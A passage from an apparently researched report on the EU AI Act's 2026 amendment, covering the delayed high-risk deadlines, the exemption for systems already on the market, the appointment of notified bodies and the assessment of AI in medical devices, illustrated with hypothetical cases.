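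The EU's data protection bodies took a position between the two sides. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, accepted that some of the reasons for the delay might be "at least partially objective", but raised concerns about its effect on fundamental rights while AI was changing quickly. They asked Parliament and the Council to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency, and to keep any delay as short as possible. According to a summary on the law blog Inside Privacy, *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus*, they also warned that the delay would leave more high-risk systems outside the rules, because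 those systems would already be on the market when the rules began.

The suggestion to split the rules was reasonable, because a provider does not need a European standard to tell customers what its software is for and how often it makes mistakes. Parliament and the Council nevertheless postponed all the requirements for high-risk systems together. The data protection bodies had more success on registration. The Commission wanted to end registration for systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk category, and the EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned in a press release that this would encourage providers to claim the exemption without good reason. The final law kept the registration duty in a shorter form.

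### How the dates became fixed

The European Parliament's negotiating position of 26 March, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), removed the link between the application dates and standards. It kept the Commission's two latest possible dates as the only dates. The Council also agreed to fixed dates.

Fixing the dates gave certainty but removed the chance of an earlier start. That probably made little difference. To bring the Annex III rules forward, the Commission would have had to decide before 2 June 2027, and one of the main standards is not due until 30 May 2027. The Commission could have relied on guidelines instead, but it was late with those as well.

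Because the dates are fixed, the rules will also start even if the standards are still missing. Under a recital in the final law, the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time", but there is no consequence if it doesn't. One of these measures, guidance with a template for monitoring systems after sale, is due on 2 September 2027, only three months before providers have to monitor their systems. Another postponement would require another law. After one delay, some companies may count on a second and be unprepared if it doesn't come.

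Negotiators missed their target of a deal in late April 2026 because they disagreed about the product laws in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They settled on a compromise in May, which left little time for the formal steps. If the amendment had not been in force by 2 August 2026, the old date would have applied in the meantime. *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* (2026), an online compliance guide, therefore advised companies to plan for both August 2026 and December 2027.

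The Official Journal records that Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Their presidents signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. EPRS gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which does not match this record.

### The calendar

| What applies | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
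| General provisions and the first bans, such as the ban on emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules on notified bodies, duties for general-purpose models, governance and most penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General start date for all rules without a date of their own, including fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
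| Bans on AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) available in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| **High-risk systems listed in Annex III** | **2 August 2026** | **2 December 2027** |
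| **High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I** | **2 August 2027** | **2 August 2028** |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Existing AI components of large EU databases, such as the Schengen Information System | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

The Commission wanted to give existing systems until February 2027 to comply with the rules on marking AI-generated content, while Parliament wanted to give them until November 2026. The two institutions compromised on December 2026.

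High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply only if they were already on the market when the high-risk rules began. A system that first goes on sale in 2028 must comply from the start, even if all its customers are public authorities. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a calendar from a privacy think tank, lists August 2030 as the compliance date for these systems. On its own, that entry could suggest that a city council may buy new, unassessed software until then.

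### What applies already

Chapter III of the Act contains the rules on high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed only three of its five sections. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the updated Article 113, which sets the dates. Together with the structure of the chapter, it gives this result:

- **Section 1, classification:** postponed, except for the Commission's duty to publish guidelines.
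- **Section 2, requirements for systems:** postponed.
- **Section 3, duties of providers and deployers:** postponed.
- **Section 4, notifying authorities and notified bodies:** has applied since 2 August 2025.
- **Section 5, standards, conformity assessment, certificates and registration:** has applied since 2 August 2026, because Article 113 gives it no date of its own.

Article 43, which sets out the assessment procedures, is in Section 5, so it has applied since August 2026. But Article 16, which requires providers to put their systems through one of those procedures before sale, is in Section 3, which does not apply yet. A company can therefore sell an unassessed hiring tool today without breaking the AI Act.

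Some articles in Section 5 also impose duties directly, but the sensible reading is that no provider has to assess, certify or register anything under these rules until December 2027. Article 49, for example, requires a provider to register a high-risk system before sale, and read alone it seems to apply already. However, a system counts as high-risk only under Article 6, which is in Section 1 and does not yet apply to any system. The requirements that an assessor would check are also on hold.

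Section 5 took effect early, so its rule on the presumption of conformity was already in force when the Commission cited the quality management standard EN 18286 in October 2026. The Commission can also adopt common specifications now. A provider of face-recognition software that expects to need a certificate can prepare its application before the deadline if it finds a notified body able to take the work.

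### The exemption for systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system from the Act if it was on the market or in use before the start date, unless its design changes significantly from that date onwards. The exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities. It covers deployers as well as providers, so an employer that uses an exempt hiring tool does not take on the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The bans in Article 5 still apply.

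The article refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", which is imprecise because the sections of that chapter start to apply on different dates. The natural reading is 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, likewise interpreted the proposal as moving the cut-off for existing systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The postponement may therefore have permanently exempted systems launched in those 16 months, rather than only delaying the rules for them.

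The European Parliament and Council also clarified in a recital that the exemption extends to later units of the same product. If a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a "type and model" on the market before the cut-off, it can keep selling units of that type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. One genuine sale in November 2027 could therefore exempt thousands of later sales.

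There are good reasons for such an exemption, mainly for systems that were in use before anyone knew the rules. Their providers may no longer have the records that the technical documentation requires, and customers would suffer if working software suddenly became illegal. These reasons are much less convincing for a product that a company develops in 2027, three years after the Act was published.

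The exemption gives companies an incentive to launch before the cut-off and then avoid redesigning the product. It is unknown how many will do so. Most software companies would find it hard to freeze a design, because customers expect improvements and competitors keep releasing new versions. A tool built on another company's general-purpose model may have to change, because the supplier can retire that model. Some buyers may also insist on a CE mark. The incentive is probably strongest for simple scoring programs that can run for a decade with little maintenance. These programs can still do harm, for example by scoring people using old data that no longer reflects the population.

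The exemption depends largely on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the Act treats this as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But that test depends partly on what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, and an exempt system has never had one, so it is unclear whether a provider could use its own older plans to argue that an update was foreseen. The recital on the exemption adds to the uncertainty, because one sentence requires the design to remain "unchanged" while another refers only to significant changes. The article itself refers to significant changes, and a recital cannot override it, so a security patch should not end the exemption.

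### Three cases

In March 2027 a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants, and it leaves the software unchanged. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use under Annex III, but the first sale comes before 2 December 2027, so the tool is exempt. The company does not have to carry out internal control, draw up the technical documentation or register the tool. It can still sell the same version to a new customer in 2031.

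Under the original calendar, this tool would have had to comply from its first day on sale. A competitor that launches an identical product on 2 December 2027 must meet every requirement, even though both products pose the same risks to applicants. The first company should keep dated contracts and an archived copy of the software, because an authority might later ask it to prove the date of the first sale and show that the design has not changed.

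In May 2028 the company redesigns the same tool, replacing the ranking model with one that also scores video interviews. This alters how the tool judges people and would almost certainly be a significant change. The company must therefore comply in full, including internal control and registration, before it sells the new version. If that version also inferred applicants' emotions from their faces, the company would first have to check whether the ban on emotion recognition at work covers it.

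The technical documentation could be the hardest part if the company reuses training data from 2026 whose source it did not record when collecting it. An exempt provider that expects to redesign its product one day would be wise to record its data sources anyway.

Customers who stay on the old version can probably keep using it under the exemption, because its design has not changed. If the company runs the software online and moves everyone to the new version, no exempt version remains in use. If the company had put the redesigned tool on the market in October 2027, the new version would also have been exempt, so companies have a reason to bring forward redesigns as well as launches.

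**An older system used by a public authority.** A city's welfare office has used a program since 2024 to assess claims for housing benefit. Deciding on public benefits is a listed use, so the program would be high-risk if it were new. Because it was in use before December 2027, it can continue without an assessment for now. Unlike the private hiring tool, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes it. If the supplier redesigns it significantly in 2028, it must comply then.

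By this deadline, the supplier must assess the program and document how it works, and the welfare office must meet the requirements for deployers, such as assigning competent staff to oversee it. If the supplier has gone out of business or refuses to do the work, the office may have to replace the program. The office would be sensible to raise this when the contract next comes up for renewal, since a public tender for new software can easily take more than a year. Until August 2030, housing benefit claimants could be subject to a program that has been in use for six years without any assessment under the Act.

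## Appointing the assessors, 2025 to 2028

From 2 December 2027, some providers of biometric systems will need a certificate from a notified body before they can sell those systems. The rules on appointing notified bodies have applied since August 2025, and by March 2026 two testing companies had announced that they were accredited to assess biometric AI. Accreditation is only one step towards becoming a notified body. As of June 2026, most member states had not appointed the national authorities needed for the next step.

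### From application to listing

Suppose a laboratory in Milan wants to certify face-recognition software like that of the hypothetical football company. Under Articles 28 to 35 of the AI Act, it would go through these steps:

1. It asks Italy's accreditation body to examine whether it is competent to assess such systems. This is the usual route, but it is optional.
2. It applies to Italy's notifying authority. The application states which assessment procedures and types of AI system the laboratory wants to cover, and includes the accreditation certificate. A laboratory without a certificate must supply other evidence of its competence.
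3. The authority checks whether the laboratory meets the requirements of Article 31. The officials who make the final decision must not be the ones who carried out the check.
4. If the laboratory passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states.
5. They have the usual two weeks to object, or two months if the laboratory has no accreditation certificate. If anyone objects, the Commission consults Italy and the laboratory, and then decides whether the notification is justified.
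6. If nobody objects, the laboratory can start work as a notified body, and the Commission adds it to a public list.

The Act sets no deadline for the third step, so the whole process could take far longer than the objection periods suggest.

The public list is in a database called NANDO, which stands for "New Approach Notified and Designated Organisations", according to *ASR006 Accreditatie voor aanmelding voor Europese richtlijnen en verordeningen* (2025), a rulebook from the Dutch accreditation body RvA. Under the European Commission's *Article 35*, each notified body has a single identification number, even if it works under several EU laws, and the list must show which activities it may carry out. A football club should therefore check the activities as well as the number, because a body notified only for lifts cannot certify face recognition.

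Accreditation bodies examine assessors against international standards, and the choice of standard determines which skills an assessor has to prove. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that neither the EU nor the member states have fixed a standard for assessments under Annex VII. The association of European accreditation bodies has made a non-binding recommendation to use EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, because an Annex VII assessment covers a system's technical documentation as well as the provider's quality system. An organisation accredited only under EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for auditors of management systems, would not have shown that it can examine the AI itself. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, so they know accreditation from the inside but also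 have a stake in it.

### What Article 31 requires

A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else in the supply chain with an economic interest in the system. For example, a football club that uses a system could not own the notified body that certifies that system. The body, its senior managers and its assessors also may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although the body may use an assessed system it needs for its own operations.

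Article 31 also bans notified bodies from any activity that might conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. The laboratory could not advise the football company on how to reduce false alerts for darker-skinned women and then decide whether the result was good enough. It could still explain why it had refused a certificate.

A notified body must always have enough technical, scientific, legal and administrative staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data and of the Act's requirements. It may subcontract work if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible and needs enough in-house expertise to judge the subcontractor's work. An auditing firm could therefore not hire a university to test the football software and then approve the results without evaluating them.

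Assessors may see training data and, in rare cases, the model itself, so their staff and subcontractors must keep what they learn confidential, except from the notifying authority or where the law requires disclosure. Confidentiality protects trade secrets but also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how thorough an assessment was.

Article 31 requires a notified body to have "appropriate" liability insurance, unless its member state takes on the liability, but sets no minimum amount. The insurance helps someone harmed by a certified system only if national law allows a claim against the certifier, and national courts disagreed about such claims in the breast implant cases.

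The notifying authority must keep monitoring the bodies it has appointed, and must restrict, suspend or withdraw an appointment if a body no longer meets the requirements. If the Commission doubts a body's competence, it can investigate, and it can withdraw the appointment itself if the member state does not act.

### Which countries can appoint assessors

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. By 17 June 2026, nine had appointed both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, according to a tracker run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. They were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had published plans or made partial progress, and six had appointed no authority. According to the tracker's country entries, none of these 18 states had formally appointed a notifying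 authority, so Italy was the only one of the EU's five largest economies to have one.

The nine states organised the work in different ways. Hungary gave it to its accreditation body, while Finland, Ireland and Slovenia divided it among several ministries and agencies. In Cyprus, the Commissioner of Communications both appoints assessors and supervises AI systems on the market. The European Commission's *Article 70* permits such combinations if the authority remains independent and impartial. A combined authority needs fewer specialists, which matters in a small country, but it might be slow to criticise a system certified by an assessor it appointed.

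The count of nine may be too high. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported in August 2026 that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*). The tracker counts Denmark as complete because of a law in force since August 2025. Both could be right if that law does not cover the rules that started to apply in August 2026.

Several states still had no authority on the Commission's list of national contacts on 7 September, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*. That list covers market surveillance, so it is only indirect evidence about notifying authorities. The Commission may start infringement proceedings against states that failed to designate a market surveillance authority on time, according to its *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

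### Two accredited companies

The German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March that the Dutch accreditation body RvA had accredited it for all three biometric uses in Annex III: remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by biometric traits. DEKRA described itself as the first company with such an accreditation. Two weeks later, its British competitor BSI (2026) announced a "temporary accreditation" from RvA for the same three uses. RvA's general rules (2025) include temporary accreditation under restrictive conditions, which may be what BSI holds, although its announcement mentions no conditions.

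Neither DEKRA nor BSI said that it had been notified. A customer could easily miss this, because DEKRA described itself as "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" and BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* advertises "Accredited CE certification". But according to the 2026 amendment, only bodies designated under the AI Act can carry out the Act's conformity assessments. Until it is designated, a favourable report from either company could help a provider prepare, but would not count as the certificate that Article 43 requires. It is unclear whether any organisation had become a notified body under the Act by early December 2026.

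Assessors normally apply for accreditation and notification in the country where they are established, so DEKRA and BSI will probably seek notification through Dutch subsidiaries. In June 2026 both companies were ready to apply, but there was no Dutch authority to apply to. The Netherlands had only a draft law, under which ten authorities would both appoint assessors and supervise the market.

### The single application and the codes

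The 2026 amendment is meant to speed up appointments. Under the new Article 28(8), an organisation that wants to work under both the AI Act and one or more product laws, such as the one on medical devices, can submit a single application and go through one combined assessment. Existing notified bodies can use the same procedure to add the AI Act.

Assessors can submit a single application for appointment under both the AI Act and a product law only if the product law provides for one. The authority that appoints assessors under that law then handles the combined application, unless the member state chooses another. States that are late in appointing a notifying authority for AI could therefore still process some applications. A newcomer that wants to assess only face recognition cannot use this route, because biometric systems fall under Annex III, not a product law. If DEKRA and BSI apply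 for biometrics alone, they can still reuse documents from their other appointments. The Commission also plans guidelines on the competence of assessors and the appointment procedure.

The second change is a list of 22 codes in a new Annex XIV, which define what a notified body may assess. Eleven codes beginning with AIP refer to product laws. Three codes beginning with AIB cover the biometric uses, and eight beginning with AIH describe the technology. An applicant combines them to specify its field:

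| System | Code for the use | Code for the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at football grounds | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Software that detects anger in callers' voices | AIB 0203, emotion recognition | AIH 0202, signals and audio |
| The same voice software, built on a general-purpose model | AIB 0203, emotion recognition | AIH 0301, generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models |

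A notified body with only the codes in the second row should not assess the system in the third. If the football software updated its stored faces after each match, its assessor might also need AIH 0205, the code for systems that learn from their environment.

The combinations should make it harder for an expert in voice analysis to certify cameras. But some codes are very broad. AIH 0401 covers AI agents and every emerging technology without its own code, so one can learn little from it about what an assessor can do. The Commission can add or change codes by delegated act. DEKRA and BSI obtained their accreditations before the codes existed, and their announcements list uses but no technologies. They will have to specify both when they apply for notification.

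### Assessments under the AI Office

The amendment also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising two kinds of AI systems under Article 75(1). The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. This excludes regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the Digital Services Act.

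If one of these systems is high-risk and needs third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the assessment as well. The provider applies to the Commission, which must assign the work to a notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the assignment immediately if the body performs it inadequately. The provider pays the notified body directly.

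Very few systems are likely to meet all these conditions. Compulsory third-party assessment applies only to some biometric systems and some regulated products, and Article 75(1) largely leaves products to national authorities. The call-centre software that detects angry customers could meet them if its seller also developed the underlying model. If the seller used another company's model, it would choose its own notified body. A very large social network that identified strangers in photographs could also meet the conditions. A model developer's recruitment tool would not, because its provider uses internal control, although the AI Office would supervise it after sale.

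On a literal reading, the rule could also cover medical software built into a very large search engine, because the exception for regulated products applies only to systems built by the model's maker. But Article 75(1e) may have almost no practical effect once the standards are complete and biometric providers can switch to internal control.

The rules are less clear when a model developer sells face recognition to the police. Article 43 gives the assessment to a market surveillance authority, but Article 75(1e) puts the AI Office in charge. The Commission could reconcile the two rules by giving the assessment to the market surveillance authority, but the amendment does not specify whether it should.

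Few preparations are visible so far. Brinsa reports that the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work, had assessment before sale on its agenda for 17 September 2026. The AI Office has a small technical staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit, which deals with general-purpose models, has 36 people. The amendment calls for adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. Article 75(1e) contains no criteria for choosing a notified body, no fee scale and no time limit. The Commission can choose only from bodies that member states have already appointed.

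After a system is sold, Article 75a gives the AI Office much stronger powers than any notified body has. The Office can order a company to explain its system and provide access to it, enter and seal business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside experts. It could use these powers to compare a company's records with its product, which nobody did at PIP. For systems built into very large platforms, however, the European Parliament and Council want supervision to start from the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. Because the first audits had weaknesses, the AI Office would be wise to run its own tests too.

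### The shortage of assessors and who pays them

Nobody knows how many providers will need a notified body at the end of 2027. The number could be small, because the duty covers only new or significantly changed biometric systems, but if the standards are late, all of those systems will need one. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* describes similar worries about bottlenecks among assessors of medical devices, who must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Assessors of biometric systems and medical devices will probably compete for the same AI specialists.

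A provider that cannot find a notified body in time cannot lawfully sell a new biometric system that needs a certificate. This risk gives providers another reason to launch before December 2027 and use the exemption for existing systems. A shortage would also make it harder to replace a notified body that closes. Under Article 36, the closed body's certificates can remain valid for nine months only if another notified body takes responsibility for the systems, and that body must fully reassess them in that time. If there were only two or three notified bodies, the others might not have enough staff to do this.

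The shortage of notified bodies could have one advantage, since a provider that can choose between only two has little chance of finding a lenient one. But notifying authorities may come under pressure to accept weak applicants so that companies can sell their products. Other member states have only two weeks to notice such a mistake, so much depends on how strictly the accreditation bodies assess applicants.

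The payment arrangement is harder to defend. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the use of private assessors who have contracts with the companies they assess. Article 31 rules out consultancy and shared ownership, but a notified body still has a commercial interest in keeping its clients. It may also sell them other services. BSI, for example, offers to test algorithms and datasets. Testing is different from consultancy, but if a body's testers have already told a paying client that its data are sound, its assessors might find it awkward to conclude the opposite.

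Under Article 75(1e), the Commission rather than the provider chooses the notified body, which matches one part of the reform tested in Gujarat. The provider still pays the body directly but cannot reward a favourable result with the next contract, so direct payment probably does less harm than it would if the provider also chose the body. All other providers that need a notified body choose and pay it themselves, except where a public authority does the assessment.

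Neither arrangement includes the repeat measurements used in Gujarat. Articles 28 to 39 require notifying authorities to monitor notified bodies, but not to repeat any tests. The authorities could ask a second laboratory to repeat a sample of the tests behind each body's certificates, such as those measuring error rates for different groups of football supporters.

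## Medical devices and other regulated products, 2017 to 2028

Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own systems, but AI in regulated products will often go to a notified body, because EU law already required an outside check of the product. The rules for AI in these products apply from 2 August 2028. Medical devices will probably account for much of the work, and their notified bodies have already gone through one difficult change of law.

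### When AI in a product is high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or it is itself such a product.
2. That law requires a third party to assess the product before sale.

Section A of the annex now lists 11 laws, which cover toys, recreational boats, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). Section B lists laws on products such as cars, aircraft and trains. The AI Act's requirements apply to Section B products only through those laws.

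The 2026 amendment rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI does not qualify if it is used only for aspects of convenience, user assistance, efficiency, automation or quality control that are unrelated to safety.

A lift might use a camera and AI to stop its doors from closing on a passenger. That AI system is a safety component, and lifts need assessment by a notified body, so it is high-risk. The same lift might use AI to predict demand and send empty cars to busy floors. If that software fails, people wait longer but nobody gets hurt, so it is not a safety component.

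A gas boiler with AI that adjusts the flame to save fuel is a harder case. If a fault in the AI could fill a home with carbon monoxide, the AI is a safety component, even though the manufacturer may call its function performance optimisation. The manufacturer might reply that a separate sensor would shut off the gas in time, so a failure of the AI alone endangers nobody. It is unclear from the definition whether such backups should be taken into account.

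The amendment also excludes products that need outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. A manufacturer that decides its AI is not a safety component does not have to register that decision, unlike a provider that claims the exemption for Annex III systems. A notified body that examines the whole product may still notice a wrong decision.

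### One assessment under the product law

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems become part of that procedure, so no separate assessment is needed. The notified body also audits the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The provider can build this system into the one it already runs under the product law.

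Parts of the procedure for biometric systems also apply, including the assessors' access to training data and their power to run further tests. During the negotiations, BSI (2026) asked lawmakers to restore the references to these checks so that notified bodies could examine the datasets behind AI in products. The final text includes those references.

Some product laws, such as toy law, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended article, the manufacturer of a ride-on toy car that brakes by itself could keep this option only if it had also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and those standards do not exist yet.

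The same paragraph adds that manufacturers need not choose third-party assessment "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system". This sentence probably does not allow a toy manufacturer without AI standards to assess itself, because the condition about standards is more specific and would otherwise have no effect, but a manufacturer could argue that it does. Medical device law does not allow self-assessment for devices above the lowest risk class.

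A system can fall under both a product law and Annex III. For example, software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is listed in Annex III and may also be a medical device. The provider must then follow the product procedure, so software that could have gone through internal control as a stand-alone system may need a notified body. The amendment does not specify whether such a system must comply from December 2027, the date for Annex III, or from August 2028, the date for products, so a cautious provider would plan for the earlier date.

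### Software that reads chest X-rays

A hypothetical company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's list. The 2017 medical devices regulation sorts devices by rising risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Notified bodies assess everything above class I and a few devices within it. Software that informs a diagnosis is normally at least class IIa, and it moves up if a wrong decision could seriously harm or kill someone. A missed collapsed lung could do either, so this software would probably be class IIb or III.

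The software therefore needs assessment by a notified body, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The same will be true of the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, such as those for diagnostic imaging, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

From August 2028, the assessment would work like this:

1. The company applies to a notified body that may assess both medical devices and AI that processes images. In the new list of codes, these are AIP 0111 and AIH 0204.
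2. It submits one set of technical documentation, with its clinical evidence and the information on AI that Annex IV requires.
3. Auditors check its quality management system against both laws.
4. Assessors examine the documentation and, where relevant, the data used to train and test the software.
5. If the software passes, the body issues a certificate under medical device law. Article 43(3) leaves out the passage in Annex VII on issuing a separate AI certificate, so this one should cover both laws.
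6. The company signs a single declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark with the body's number.

Device law already requires the company to show that the software performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The AI Act adds more detailed duties on training data, logs and human oversight. Suppose the company tests its software on X-rays that show 200 collapsed lungs, with these invented results:

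| Patients with a collapsed lung | Number | Found by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Already had a chest drain | 120 | 117 (97.5%) |
| Had no chest drain | 80 | 60 (75%) |
| All | 200 | 177 (88.5%) |

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and it shows up on X-rays. If most of the training images came from patients who already had one, the software may have learned to recognise the tube. Although the overall figure is 88.5%, the software misses a quarter of the untreated patients, who are the ones it is supposed to find.

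The company might not know this, because hospital records may not state which images show a drain. An assessor who read only the documentation would see 88.5%. An assessor with access to the images could ask a radiologist to mark the drains and then recalculate the results.

The assessor should also look at what happens to the X-rays that the software ranks last. A radiologist who trusts the list may not open them for hours, so a case the software missed could wait longer than it would without the software. The company could measure this in a trial by recording how long each patient waited.

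### Assessor shortages under the 2017 rules

The medical devices regulation required every notified body to obtain a new designation, even if it had certified devices for decades. Bodies could apply from November 2017, and the first received its designation in January 2019. In October 2025 there were 51 designated bodies, according to *Simplification* (2025), a paper by BVMed, the German device industry's association. There were 78 under the old rules in 2012. Britain's departure from the EU explains part of the fall.

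Certificates came slowly. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications under the new regulation and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates, according to figures the Commission gave when it proposed giving manufacturers more time to comply. In an industry survey that year, manufacturers reported average waits of 13 to 18 months.

The EU extended the transition periods several times, which A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes to the notified bodies' lack of capacity. Some critical devices disappeared from the market and others ran short, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The regulation's demand for more clinical evidence from manufacturers also contributed to these problems. Team-NB (2025), the European association of notified bodies for medical devices,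 argued that frequent changes and extensions leave companies unevenly prepared, which makes assessments more expensive.

The current extension lets many older devices stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. Notified bodies may therefore be finishing their assessments of the last of these devices just as the AI requirements start in August 2028.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) now sets time limits for notified bodies that assess medical devices. They apply from 25 February 2027, but not to assessments under contracts signed before then. Arnold & Porter's *EU Implements New Rules On Uniform Procedural Requirements For Notified Body Assessments* (2026) lists the limits for a first certificate:

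| Step | Maximum | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the application and signing the contract | 30 days | The body receives the complete application |
| Auditing the quality management system | 120 days | The body begins its audit programme |
| Verifying the product | 90 days | The body begins assessing the technical documentation |
| Deciding and issuing the certificate | 20 days | The body finishes its last review |

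If the steps ran one after another, they would take at most 260 days, or about eight and a half months. That is well below the waits reported in 2022, but the figures are not directly comparable because the clock stops whenever the manufacturer has to answer questions or correct a fault. The two longest limits also begin only when the body starts work, so an application could still wait in a queue after both sides have signed the contract. The body must have procedures for agreeing the shortest possible timetable with the manufacturer, which may reduce delays.

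The notified body also has time limits for updates. It has 30 days to review a planned substantial change, 90 more if it needs further assessment, and 20 to issue a supplement to the certificate. An improvement to the X-ray company's model could therefore take 140 days to clear, not counting pauses. Software companies usually release updates far more often than that, so the company would have good reason to describe likely changes in its first application.

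Notified bodies must also warn a manufacturer if costs will exceed the estimate by more than 10%. From 2028, they must report each year on how long their assessments take and what they cost. Arnold & Porter expects this to help manufacturers choose between bodies. The reports will cover speed and price but not how many faults each body finds, so manufacturers could choose quick assessors over careful ones.

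### The January 2028 deadline

Article 43(3) of the AI Act lets existing notified bodies for products assess AI within the product procedure if their current notification already shows that they meet four of the Act's requirements on independence and expertise. They must also apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before its rules for products start.

The text does not make clear when existing bodies lose this power. According to a recital, they should have it for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, before any product has to meet the AI requirements. The article itself sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. A body that applies on time and is still waiting for its designation in August 2028 could apparently carry on under the article, but not under the recital. The article carries more legal weight, but a manufacturer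 would not want its certificate to depend on that argument.

It may also be hard to prove that a notification from, say, 2021 covered expertise in AI. As BVMed noted, almost all the bodies designated under the medical devices regulation are allowed to assess medical software. But experience with ordinary software does not guarantee that an assessor can spot a flaw like the one involving chest drains.

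In April 2025, Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) called the timetable tight and welcomed talks between member states on a coordinated approach to designation. That October, Team-NB warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act, according to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*. BVMed asked for at least 24 more months.

The lawmakers gave manufacturers 12 more months. They also introduced the temporary power for existing bodies, the list of codes, and the single application, which means a body designated under several product laws now has to apply only once under the AI Act.

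In a statement on the May 2026 agreement, Team-NB complained that legislators had let almost two years pass largely unused. It expected designation procedures to begin in early 2027 at best, leaving less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. It also pointed out that missing standards make each assessment more complex. It predicted bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" for medical devices.

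Team-NB is an interested party, because its members would benefit from an easier designation. But its timetable is plausible. Early 2027 to August 2028 is about a year and a half, and the first designation under the 2017 regulation took 14 months. The first wave of applications should be smaller under the AI Act than under that regulation, because the Act's exemption for existing systems will cover X-ray software already on the market when the rules start.

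### Removing duplicate requirements

The AI Act and the medical devices regulation both require risk management, a quality system and technical documentation, so a manufacturer can end up doing the same work twice. The European Parliament and Council therefore added Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where the AI Act's duties can be limited for regulated products. The duties can be limited only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall.

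The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The duty to keep documents would be an easy candidate, since both laws require the X-ray company to keep its technical documentation for at least ten years. Risk management is harder because device law concentrates on harm to patients and users, while the AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights. The Commission could let the company rely on its medical risk file for safety but still require it to examine whether the software works less well for some groups. Article 10 is a poor candidate because device law has no comparably detailed rules on training data.

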